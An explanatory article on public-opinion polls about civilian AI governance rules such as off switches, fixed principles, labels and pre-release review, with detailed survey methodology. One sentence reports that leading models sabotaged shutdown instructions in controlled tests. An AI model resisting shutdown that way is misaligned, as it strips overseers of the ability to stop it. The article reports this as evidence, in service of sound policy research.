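# How the public ranks proposed rules for governing advanced AI outside military settings

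## The rules on offer and how surveys put them in order

Researchers who study public opinion on AI governance try to find out which rules people want for AI systems and which they would put first. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their expected successors, including systems that would exceed human ability. Outside military settings, the rules apply to the companies that build these systems, the businesses and public bodies that run them and, sometimes, the people who use them.

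*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew on a database of 1,872 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The research is still young, and more than half of the public surveys in the database date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers have no standard wording for the questions, so two polls that seem to cover the same rule have often measured opinion on different things. Even so, surveys repeatedly find that people favour regulating AI and have only low to middling trust in companies or governments to do it well.

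Knowing how the public ranks the proposed rules helps lawmakers because they have limited time to legislate and some rules interfere with each other. For instance, a ban on more powerful AI systems would leave an official reviewer with few new systems to examine.

### Shutdown, principles and warnings

A shutdown mechanism, which pollsters usually call an off switch, is a rule or device that guarantees people can stop an AI system. The EU's AI Act already requires one for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under *Article 14*, the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and the system must come to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because a system that controls machinery could do harm by stopping abruptly.

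For the most powerful systems the idea is vaguer. The AI Policy Institute, in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on its June 2026 poll of American voters, sorts the possible controls into three layers:

- **Access to chips.** Developers need specialised hardware to train and run the largest models. Governments could license access to it, or require hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies proof of what it is and what it is running.
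- **The deployed model.** A company can cut off access through its API (the interface through which other firms' software calls the model), restrict particular abilities, or apply graded corrections that stop short of full shutdown.
- **Power and network.** Someone can cut the electricity or the connection, or enter the data centre.

Each way of shutting down an AI model has limits. Chip controls do little in the short term to stop a model that is already running. Cutting off access does not stop copies held by other people, which normally exist once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Cutting the power works on only one building and shuts down everything else running there. The institute's question did not specify a method, so respondents who agreed with it may have had quite different ones in mind. Engineers also do not yet know how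 to guarantee the shutdown that respondents endorsed, and the institute cites controlled tests in which leading models sabotaged shutdown instructions.

A fixed behavioural principle, such as "never help anyone make a biological weapon", is a requirement on what an AI system may or may not do, whatever its user or operator wants. A recent legal example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which extended the AI Act's list of prohibited practices to cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

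The drafters spent several long paragraphs on the limits of this rule, although it sounds absolute. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider may still develop the underlying technical capability. A user who generates a forbidden image by accident has not broken the rule, and testers may try to make a system fail in order to check that it complies. Poll respondents see a one-line version of a principle, so we can infer little from their support about how they would view the exceptions.

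"Warning indicator" covers two very different things. One is a notice that informs users but leaves them to decide what to do. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the duties that have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be told from the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must label it in a way that viewers can perceive without special tools. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. For systems already on the market, this marking duty has applied since 2 December.

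The other sense of "warning" is a sign of danger that triggers action, such as an incident report or a test result showing that a model can help with a cyberattack. Article 14 contains a modest form of this, requiring that overseers be able to monitor a high-risk system so they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. An alarm is useful only if someone has decided in advance what should trigger it and what must happen next. If the required response is a halt, the warning is the first part of a shutdown mechanism. A pollster who asks only about "warnings" cannot tell whether respondents want labels on videos or alarms in laboratories.

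### The rival rules

Pre-release review is safety testing or official examination of a system before its developer makes it available. It can be voluntary or compulsory, and the difference matters a good deal. In the questionnaire for the June poll, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), "voluntary review" means companies could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models, and "required review" means they would have to submit those models before release.

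Liability rules make someone answer for harm after it has happened, but they differ in whom they hold responsible. The institute included one form of liability in an option called "no regulation", under which users bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the producers of models face no additional duties. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had asked voters about holding the companies accountable; it published the results as *New Poll* (2026). Support for either position could be reported as "the public supports liability", though the two are close to opposites.

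Another option is a ban. The AI Policy Institute's version would make it illegal, "for the time being", to build systems more powerful than existing ones until further research had proved they would be safe. This is closer to a moratorium, so someone who would reject a permanent ban might well accept it. The last option is to add no new rules.

Pollsters also combine several rules into one option. The institute's "regulatory guardrails" option includes mandatory safety and security standards and two fixed principles, one against helping to create bioweapons and one against evading human control. Respondents who pick it endorse the whole package, so their answers don't show how much each part contributed to their choice.

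### Where civilian rules stop

Governments regulate military AI separately. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Legislators settled on this exclusion late in the negotiations, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers. *Recital 24*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, justifies it on the grounds that defence policy has its own chapter in the EU treaties, that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force, and that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

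The Act applies according to how a system is used, so the same system can be covered in one use and exempt in another. A firm that markets one product to armies and hospitals must make it comply with the Act. An army that buys a civilian system and uses it for defence is exempt. A police force that takes over a military system must bring it into compliance, because the Act covers law enforcement. Verfassungsblog points out that national security is exempt and public security is not, though the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

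Poll questions further blur the line between civilian and military rules. One item in the AI Policy Institute's questionnaire described government tests of whether new models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". The rule is civilian because it covers commercial models before release, but a respondent could easily be thinking about war. In the poll, 59% supported it. The next item, on a formal safety review, mentioned no weapons and had 65% support.

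The evidence does not show that mentioning weapons lowered support by six points, because the first item described an existing collaboration with companies and the second a possible executive order, and the critics' arguments differed too. Republicans gave the two items almost the same support (65% and 66%), so the gap comes from Democrats and independents, though the questionnaire does not show why. Other evidence suggests that the military setting matters. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a July 2023 poll in which 41% of US voters preferred international to national rules for AI in general, and 60% wanted international rules for military uses such as nuclear weapons.

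### Rating, choosing and ranking

In a rating question, respondents say how much they support one rule, without comparing it with others. The off-switch item was a rating question with the options agree, disagree and not sure. In a paired choice, or forced choice, respondents pick between two rules or approaches. The AI Policy Institute, for example, had them choose between required and voluntary review. In a ranking question, respondents put a whole list in order. For long lists, researchers may use best-worst scaling, which builds the order from small sets of items.

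The Future of Life Institute showed respondents pairs of opposing statements. The answers work as ratings, even though the format resembles a paired choice, because each principle was paired with its own opposite rather than with another rule.

The same people, with the same opinions, can produce a different order under each survey method. An invented example has 100 people and three rules: an off switch, a principle that AI must never deceive its users, and a label on AI output.

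- Forty people fear losing control of AI. They put the switch first, the principle second and the label third, and they support all three.
- Thirty-five care most about honesty. They put the principle first, the label second and the switch last. They oppose the switch, because it could cut off services they depend on.
- Twenty-five want as little regulation as possible. They put the label first and support nothing else, though if pressed they would take the principle over the switch.

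| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (share in support) | Label, 100% | Principle, 75% | Switch, 40% |
| Paired choices | Principle (beats label 75–25, switch 60–40) | Label (beats switch 60–40) | Switch |
| Ranking (share of first places) | Switch, 40% | Principle, 35% | Label, 25% |

The group's views are the same in every row. The label wins on ratings because no one objects to it, although only a quarter of the group think it matters most. The principle wins the paired choices because nobody ranks it last. The switch wins on first places because it has the largest bloc of supporters, but the other sixty people all rank it last.

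Even with a full ranking, the result depends on how the answers are counted. Averaging the positions instead of counting first places puts the principle first at 1.65, followed by the label at 2.15 and the switch at 2.2. Paired choices don't show whether people support either option. When the principle beats the switch by 60 to 40, 25 of those 60 votes come from people who support neither.

### Errors from sampling and wording

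A poll's margin of error is the range around its figure within which the true figure probably lies, allowing for chance in who ended up in the sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, the calculation for a simple random sample is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share giving an answer and $n$ is the number of respondents. If pollsters repeated the survey many times and drew this range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. For 1,000 people split evenly, the margin is 3.1 points.

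Published margins are often wider. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for 1,007 respondents, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports 4.7 for 1,004. The likely reason is weighting, which counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one, so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If a sample is 40% men and the electorate is 48% men, each man counts as 1.2 people. Both organisations weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote.

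Weighting makes the sample resemble the electorate but reduces precision, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 American adults. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, and multiplying that by the square root of the design effect gives the published margin of 3.48. By the same reasoning, the AI Policy Institute's poll is as precise as a random sample of about 545 people, and the Future of Life Institute's is as precise as one of about 435.

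A poll's published margin of error assumes an even split, and the margin shrinks as agreement rises above 50%. For the off-switch statement, which 86% agreed with, the published margin of 4.2 points falls to about 2.9. Subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. The smallest ones in the June poll have roughly 200 to 400 people, which gives margins of five to seven points before accounting for weighting.

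These calculations assume a random sample, which most AI polls don't have. Both institutes used web panels, and the AI Policy Institute describes its own as opt-in, meaning that its members signed up to take online surveys. Of the 112 studies whose method is recorded in the database, Dreksler and colleagues count only 18% that used a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Weighting can correct for having too few young people or Republicans, but not for differences in temperament between people who join survey panels and people who never would. The margin of error doesn't include those differences either. The AI Policy Institute notes in its defence that YouGov, a large polling firm, repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This is some reassurance, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the comparison can't reveal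 a bias that both share.

Opt-in panels also attract careless respondents. Dreksler and colleagues report that Pew Research Center found 4% to 7% of people from these panels give bogus answers, which skew positive. A related problem is agreement bias, the tendency of some respondents, including sincere ones, to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pollsters can measure it by giving half the sample the opposite statement, or avoid it by offering a choice between two positions.

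Neither problem could turn a small minority into 86%, but they do make it unsafe to compare results across question formats. In the June poll, 86% agreed with the off switch and 65% chose required review over voluntary review. These figures don't show that voters rank the switch above required review, because respondents judged a statement about the switch on its own but chose between two forms of review.

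Question order also matters, because an earlier question can bring to mind a consideration that affects a later answer. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a question about crime rates that affects how safe people feel. Respondents also tire, or stick to a position because they have already taken it. The off switch is question 20 in the AI Policy Institute's printed questionnaire. By then respondents had read two lists of dangers that included bioweapons and nuclear attacks, a statement in question 18 that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and a reference in question 19 to the prospect of systems smarter than humans. The institute describes its ordering as neutral. Asking a random half of the sample about the switch first would show how much of the agreement depends on the earlier questions.

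## Rating each principle alone: the Future of Life Institute poll of February 2026

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked American voters to rate 33 principles for AI, one at a time. At least 66% agreed with each one. The poll is therefore good evidence that voters accept such rules, but much weaker evidence of which they would put first.

The institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters through web panels on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents first chose between opposing statements about AI in six pairs. They then rated the principles on a five-point scale (strongly agree, somewhat agree, not sure, somewhat disagree, strongly disagree). There are 34 ratings for 33 principles because the institute asked about companies' honesty twice, in identical words. In the last question, respondents chose which of two principles they supported more.

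### The declaration behind the questions

The principles come from the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which groups them under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. A coalition of faith groups, labour unions, and conservative and progressive organisations gathered in New Orleans in late January to ratify it, according to the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

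*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has signatures from 313 organisations and 908 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Signing commits them to fairly little, because signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, attached its own list of demands on workers' rights. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

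The Future of Life Institute published the poll and names no polling firm. Its description of the method is almost word for word the AI Policy Institute's, so one contractor may have fielded both polls. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for the rules it asked about. Ten days before the poll, it had launched an advertising campaign for AI regulation, on which Hardin expected it to spend up to $8 million. The sponsor published the wording and result of every question, so anyone can check its summary against them. Its interest matters more in the choice of questions, because voters could react to the coalition's principles but could not propose others.

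The poll also simplified some of the principles. The declaration's rule on independent oversight applies to highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" and gives reviewers the power to prohibit them. The poll's version covers all highly autonomous systems and calls only for oversight with "genuine authority", so it is broader, and vaguer about what reviewers could do. The poll also uses the milder word "limit" where the declaration would let people "proscribe" what AI systems do. The principles on shutdown, self-replication and honesty are the same in both texts, so those results apply directly to what the coalition signed.

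### Six choices between opposing statements

In each pair, statement A gave the declaration's position and statement B argued for faster development with lighter rules.

| Subject | Statement A | Statement B | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Monopolies and shared benefits | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Relationships and children | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Freedom and personal data | 73% | 13% | 14% |
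| Responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| Overall approach to AI | 80% | 10% | 10% |

On human control, under statement A, people would decide what to delegate to AI, and powerful systems would have "a dependable off-switch". Under statement B, AI would run more independently, and safety would come from engineering, monitoring and quick repairs. On the overall approach, 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Donald Trump voters chose statement A.

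This format avoids agreement bias, which is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. But the results would be easier to interpret if the alternatives differed on only one thing, and the institute's alternatives are whole paragraphs. A voter who wants an off switch but thinks mandatory human oversight would block useful systems has to choose a paragraph they only half agree with.

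The two statements sometimes agree in part. On relationships and children, AI should be clearly labelled under statement A, and clear labels "are fine" under statement B, so the 73% result doesn't measure support for labelling. On responsibility for harm, companies would still be accountable for negligence and fraud under statement B, so the 15% who chose it were rejecting broad liability rather than all liability.

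Statement A also comes first in every pair as printed, which could have helped it because careless respondents tend to pick the first option. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured this effect for Pew in a survey of 11,114 American adults. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of seven points. The effect fell to three points after Mercer removed people who had failed trap questions, for instance by claiming to have visited the International Space Station. Even seven points is much smaller than the leads of 66 points on human control and 53 on monopolies.

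### Turning the ratings into a ranking

The next table gives the full ratings for eleven of the principles, in order of strong agreement.

| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Total agree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt shutdown of powerful AI | 69% | 14% | 14% | 2% | 1% | 83% | 1.48 |
| Honest claims by AI companies (first asking) | 69% | 14% | 14% | 2% | 1% | 83% | 1.48 |
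| Human power to override AI | 68% | 17% | 13% | 1% | 1% | 85% | 1.50 |
| Humanity stays in control | 67% | 16% | 14% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 1.44 |
| No exploiting children's attachment | 66% | 11% | 13% | 2% | 8% | 77% | 1.25 |
| No self-replication or resistance to shutdown | 62% | 14% | 18% | 2% | 4% | 76% | 1.28 |
| Labels on AI-made content | 61% | 16% | 13% | 2% | 8% | 77% | 1.20 |
| Safety tests for chatbots before release | 56% | 18% | 16% | 3% | 7% | 74% | 1.13 |
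| Independent review of highly autonomous AI | 55% | 22% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 77% | 1.27 |
| Legal liability for developers and deployers | 52% | 21% | 16% | 3% | 8% | 73% | 1.06 |
| No superintelligence until safe and publicly supported | 45% | 24% | 24% | 7% | 2% | 69% | 1.03 |

The last column turns each distribution into a single score between 2 and −2. A strong answer counts two points, a mild one counts one, disagreement is negative and "not sure" is zero:

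$$\text{mean} = \frac{2a + b - d - 2e}{100}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the percentages who strongly and somewhat agree, and $d$ and $e$ are the percentages who somewhat and strongly disagree. For shutdown, this gives (138 + 14 − 2 − 2) / 100, or 1.48.

Which principle ranks first depends on the measure. Shutdown and honest claims tie for the highest strong agreement, at 69%, while the power to override has the highest total agreement, at 85%, and the highest mean. None of these leads means much. The top four principles are within two points of each other on total agreement, where the margin of error is about 3.5 points at 83% agreement, and within 0.06 on the mean, where it is about 0.08 at a mean of 1.48. Because the same people rated all four, an analyst with the individual answers could detect smaller differences than these margins suggest. But a lead that depends on the scoring method would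 still be a poor reason to rank one rule above another.

Further down the ranking, the order depends more on how answers are scored. The ban on self-replication leads independent review by 62% to 55% on strong agreement, a gap that is probably more than chance. It trails by 76% to 77% on total agreement, because independent review had many more mild supporters. Their mean scores are nearly equal, at 1.28 and 1.27, and even that order depends on an arbitrary choice to count one strong answer as two mild ones. If a strong answer counted as fewer than 1.8 mild ones, independent review would be ahead. The poll doesn't show which weight is right. A politician who expects a hard fight over a rule might care most about strong agreement, while one who only wants to avoid offending anyone would look at disagreement.

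The ranking also depends on how "not sure" answers are counted. They are the main reason the prohibition on superintelligence has the lowest mean in the table. Only 9% disagreed with it, slightly fewer than the 10% who disagreed with labelling, but 24% were unsure. Among people who took a side, about 88% favoured each proposal. The mean treats unsure respondents as neutral, but "not sure" was the only middle option, so some of them may have been confused by the question or never have thought about it.

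### Why the scores crowd together

In 25 of the 34 ratings, total agreement is between 70% and 78%. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2022), in *Who Cares?*, call this kind of result the "abundance problem". Agreeing strongly with one proposal doesn't limit how strongly a respondent can agree with the next, so people can back everything, and their answers give little evidence of what they would give up.

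Cavaillé and colleagues propose quadratic voting as a remedy. Each respondent gets 100 credits to spend on votes for or against ten proposals. The credits used on a proposal equal the square of the votes cast on it, so one vote uses one credit, two use four and three use nine. Someone could cast three votes on every proposal, using 90 credits, or ten votes on one proposal and none on the rest. To see which method better identified people who cared, the researchers also gave respondents real tasks, such as donating to a campaign group or writing to a senator. Quadratic voting separated the more committed from the less committed better than ordinary ratings did on all six measures, although the difference was statistically clear on only three. Asking people how important each issue was to them produced no clear improvement over ratings.

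Careless respondents may add to the crowding. In Mercer's survey, 7% of the weighted sample answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. Removing people who failed the trap questions cut this to 1%. The Future of Life Institute used similar traps, asking about fictional politicians and policies, and weighted respondents by how well they did on them. This should have removed much of the automatic agreement, but probably not all of it. The rest would inflate support for every principle without changing their order much.

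The poll's final question made respondents choose one principle over another instead of rating each alone. The results were more spread out, from 70% for the most popular principle to 30% for the least. These figures appear to be win rates, meaning the share of pairings in which respondents chose a given principle. They average almost exactly 50%, as win rates must when every choice is between two principles.

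Human control came first, winning 70% of its pairings, and the rule against exploiting children came second with 69%. Shutdown, which had tied for first on strong agreement, tied for seventh with 60%, one point behind the ban on self-replication. Labelling had 54% and independent review 51%. Honest claims by companies, which had tied with shutdown in the ratings, came sixteenth with 50%, and the prohibition on superintelligence tied for twenty-fifth with 43%. A rule against AI companies having undue influence over their own regulation won only 33% of its pairings, although 72% had agreed with it. Presumably almost nobody objects to honest companies or regulators free of company influence, but many people care more about protecting children.

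Even so, the two orders are broadly alike. Across the 33 principles, the correlation between strong agreement and win rate is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. This fits an older finding from the 1980 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick judged that ratings and rankings ordered that sample's overall preferences similarly. Ratings can therefore separate the top of a long list from the bottom, but they are unreliable for the exact places, which a legislature with time for only three or four rules needs to know.

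The win rates are also hard to interpret because the institute does not state how many of the 528 possible pairs of the 33 principles each respondent saw. If each person saw one pair, a typical principle appeared only about 61 times, and the margin of error on its win rate would be more than 12 points even before allowing for weighting. With ten pairs per person, it would be about four points. Shutdown and the self-replication ban are tied in either case, but the ten-point gap between human control and shutdown could be real or due to sampling error, depending on how many pairs each person saw.

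The institute's publicity seems to have taken its order of popularity from the final question and its percentages from the ratings. Hardin calls human control the "most popular" principle, with 83% agreement, and the protection of children the "second most popular", with 77%. That order matches the win rates but not the ratings, in which several principles scored above 77%, including shutdown at 83% and the power to override at 85%.

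### Principles that contain several claims

Many of the declaration's principles have more than two parts. Pew Research Center advises pollsters to ask about one thing at a time, because answers to two-part questions are difficult to interpret.

The ban on self-replication is the clearest case of a principle that combines several rules. It says developers must not design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction. A voter who cares only about nuclear weapons would agree with it. So might one who cares only about being able to shut AI down, which the shutdown principle had already covered. A voter who supports three of the prohibitions but would allow supervised self-improvement has no answer that matches their view. This may partly explain why 18% were unsure and 4% strongly disagreed, the highest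 strong disagreement among the seven principles on human control.

The weapons clause also extends the item beyond civilian rules, and it could have attracted much of the support. In 2002 Pew Research Center asked half a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half it replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose that, which shows that one vivid part of a category can be more popular than the whole category. The 76% agreement with the self-replication ban therefore cannot be taken as a measure of opposition to self-replication in civilian systems.

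The principle on independent review calls for review *before development*, which is earlier and stricter than pre-release review, and adds that industry self-regulation is not enough. The poll's closest match to pre-release review is the principle on testing chatbots, which 74% of respondents agreed with. However, that principle concerns harm to mental health, and it begins with the words "Like drugs", which puts an argument for testing inside the question.

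Under the principle on human override, people should have both "the authority and capacity" to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems. Lawmakers can grant the authority, but engineers have to supply the capacity, so a respondent may support the first and doubt the second. The prohibition on superintelligence could be lifted only with broad scientific agreement that development can be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. The web page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shortens this to "until proven safe", which omits the need for public support. The poll never defined superintelligence. Some of the 24% who were unsure about the prohibition may not have known the word, but just as many were unsure about avoiding AI monopolies, which needs no special vocabulary.

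### What respondents had already read

Respondents read twelve paragraphs of argument about AI before rating any principle. The first paragraph, statement A on human control, contains versions of the four principles that later rated highest: people decide what to delegate, they understand and can stop the system, powerful AI has an off switch, and builders are honest about what their AI can do. Those four scored 83% to 85%. The other three principles in the same part of the poll, which were not in that paragraph, scored 69% to 77%.

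Earlier questions can change answers by this much. In November 2008 Pew Research Center asked whether Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama. The share saying yes was 66% when the question came first and 81% when it followed one about whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Likewise, someone who has just chosen a paragraph in favour of an off switch is unlikely to reject one soon afterwards.

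Still, rehearsal can't fully explain the top four. The second pair opened with a sentence against AI monopolies, yet only 69% later agreed that monopolies must be avoided. Respondents had also read the case against each position. The AI Policy Institute found 86% agreement with an off switch without showing these paragraphs, though it first asked some leading questions of its own.

### The rise in strong disagreement

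Strong disagreement was more common in the later parts of the poll, while mild disagreement changed much less. Between 1% and 4% of respondents strongly disagreed with each principle in the first part, on human control. The range was 4% to 6% in the second part, on concentration of power, and 6% to 10% in the last three.

Respondents disagreed more strongly with the later principles, probably not only because some of them may be more controversial. For example, 8% strongly disagreed that AI companies should not be allowed to stunt children's growth, and it is hard to believe that so many people think companies should be allowed to do this. Better evidence comes from a question the institute asked twice, about whether AI companies must represent their systems honestly. The first time, 83% agreed and 1% strongly disagreed. When the same people answered the identical question 26 questions later,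 76% agreed and 8% strongly disagreed, a change too large to put down to chance. The Future of Life Institute's summary gives only the 83% figure.

Any explanation of the change is inference. Respondents may have grown tired or irritated after a long run of principles that all pointed the same way. Ordinary carelessness fits less well, since Mercer found that inattentive people favour "yes" and the top of the list, and here answers moved towards the last option. Negatives such as "must not" might have confused people on some items, but the honesty principle has no negative. The layout could also have changed. In the printed questionnaire, the instructions appear before each of the first seven ratings and then stop, which would fit a switch from single questions to a grid, where it is easy to tick the same column all the way down or forget which end means agreement. The individual answers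 would show whether one small group strongly disagreed with everything from some point on.

The rise affects the ranking, whatever its cause. Respondents rated the honesty principle twice, and its mean fell from 1.48 to 1.20. If coming late lowered the mean of every principle in the last three parts by as much, labelling would have scored 1.48 at the start of the poll, level with shutdown, and the rule against exploiting children would have scored 1.53, ahead of every other principle in the table. These figures are only an illustration, because a correction of that size needs more evidence than a single repeated question. Comparisons among the seven principles on human control are more reliable, because respondents rated them one after another before most of the rise. Of these, prompt shutdown had agreement six points higher than independent review and 14 points higher than the prohibition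 on superintelligence.

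## Ranking eighteen policies: a survey of workers in three US states

Voters in the Future of Life Institute's survey rated broad principles, such as keeping humanity in control. In March 2025, for *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Claire Short and Stephen Casper asked a smaller group of 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York how far they supported 18 proposed policies for regulating AI. Seventeen of the policies had majority support. Short did the research as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and Casper works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

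### Labels first, a slowdown last

Content-labelling measures had the most support, 91% on average, and slowing the overall pace of AI development had the least, 38%. A label is a mild warning, while a slowdown is closer to a ban. Neither is a shutdown mechanism or a fixed behavioural principle, so these two figures don't show where voters would rank an off switch.

Across all 18 proposals, 75% of the answers were "support" or "strong support". If everyone answered every question, and labelling was a single proposal, the 16 proposals between the most and least popular must average about 76%. Each of them had majority support. If they were spread evenly between 50% and 91%, they would sit about 2.4 points apart and average about 70%. Their true average is higher, so at least some of them must be less than 2.4 points apart. The same crowding made the order of the Future of Life Institute's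 ratings unreliable, and the sample here is less than a third of the size.

Labelling may have ranked first largely because respondents rated policies rather than choosing between them. Labels don't stop anyone from building or using anything, so few people have a reason to object to them. When the Future of Life Institute made voters choose between principles, they chose labelling in only 54% of its pairings.

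The 38% support for a slowdown is low compared with other polls. In a national survey summarised in *AI Governance*, by the American AI policy organisation Fathom, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until the risks are better understood. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. That question covered only AGI and included both a reason for the delay and a condition for ending it. Short and Casper's proposal concerned the pace of AI development as a whole, which would include the tools that respondents use at work. The two surveys also sampled different populations, so wording may not explain the whole 45-point difference. But Fathom also found that support depends heavily on what else the question includes. When respondents had to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control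 of its own AI, coordination led by only 49% to 41%.

### Liberal and conservative respondents

Liberal-leaning respondents gave supportive answers 80% of the time and conservative-leaning ones 67%. This 13-point gap is probably real, because the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points even in the worst case for precision, where each person gave the same answer to all 18 questions. That estimate assumes a sample of roughly 185 liberals and 115 conservatives, which the overall figure of 75% implies if everyone leaned one way or the other.

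An even split between the two groups would lower the average only slightly, to 73.5%, but it could change the order of the policies. In a hypothetical example, 90% of liberals and 60% of conservatives support policy X, while 80% of liberals and 75% of conservatives support policy Y. X leads by half a point in a sample that is 62% liberal, but Y leads by 2.5 points in an evenly divided one. Applying the ranking to the whole country would require the figures for each proposal by political leaning.

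Surveying only workers also limits how far the result applies. Short and Casper call their respondents "working adults" in the title and "working-class adults" in the summary, but a surgeon, for example, is a working adult and probably not a working-class one. Either way, the survey leaves out retired people, who vote in large numbers and have less reason to worry about losing a job to AI.

### How far a rank can move by chance

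The standard error of a survey figure is its typical distance from the true figure by chance, and the usual margin of error is 1.96 times as large. In a simple random sample of 300 people, a figure of 91% has a standard error of about 1.7 points and a margin of about 3.2 points. These are about 2.5 and 4.9 points for a figure of 75%, and 2.9 and 5.7 points for 50%. By this calculation, chance cannot explain the 53-point gap between labelling and a slowdown.

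A proposal's rank is harder to pin down than its percentage, because it also depends on the errors in the other 17 percentages. To compare two proposals, an analyst needs the standard error of the difference between them. The same people rated both, so those who support both or neither cancel out. Only people who support one and not the other count:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

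Here $b$ is the share who support only the first proposal, $c$ is the share who support only the second, and $n$ is the number of respondents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 78% of the 300 respondents support compulsory audits and 74% support incident reports, with 10% supporting only audits and 6% only reports. The four-point difference has a standard error of 2.3 points and a margin of error of 4.5 points, so support for audits might not really be higher.

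That calculation assumes the pair was chosen in advance. Eighteen proposals make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, and an analyst who tests all of them at the usual 95% level should expect about eight false differences if every proposal has equal support. A simple correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among the 153 tests. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.6, and audits would need a lead of just over eight points to count as clearly ahead of incident reports. With 16 proposals between 50% and 91%, few neighbours in the ranking can be that far apart.

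Resampling, which statisticians call the bootstrap, shows the uncertainty in each rank more directly. It needs only the individual answers and a computer:

1. Draw 300 respondents at random from the original 300, putting each one back after the draw. Some people will appear twice or more, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Keep each person's 18 answers together, so that people who support one safety rule and therefore tend to support another still do so in the new sample.
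3. Work out the support for each proposal in the new sample and rank all 18.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and record every proposal's rank each time.

A proposal's rank interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its ranks. In the earlier example, incident reports would rank above audits in about 4% of the new samples. If the lead were two points instead of four, with the same standard error, this would happen in about 19%. A proposal with five such rivals, each two points behind it, would lose about one place per sample on average. A result such as "fifth, with an interval from third to ninth" would be much more informative than "fifth" alone.

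These intervals can be too narrow when proposals are nearly tied. If two proposals have equal support in the population, a sample will still separate them a little, and the resampling treats that accidental gap as real. A more cautious method uses the corrected comparisons. If three proposals are clearly ahead of a given one and six are clearly behind it, its rank among the eighteen is between fourth and twelfth.

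In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to judge the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from AI, the same number of items as the three-state survey. They showed their uncertainty more openly than most pollsters do. Their charts give each risk a bar for its 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that contains the true value with 95% probability under their statistical model, so readers can see where the bars overlap.

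Most of their conclusions concern groups of risks, because the evidence for these is stronger than for the rank of any single risk. Both voters and experts thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage if they happened. The order of the risks therefore depends on whether a pollster asks about likelihood or damage. A question about the "most important" rule is similarly ambiguous, since one respondent may pick the rule against the most likely harm and another the rule against the worst.

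### Choosing a top three

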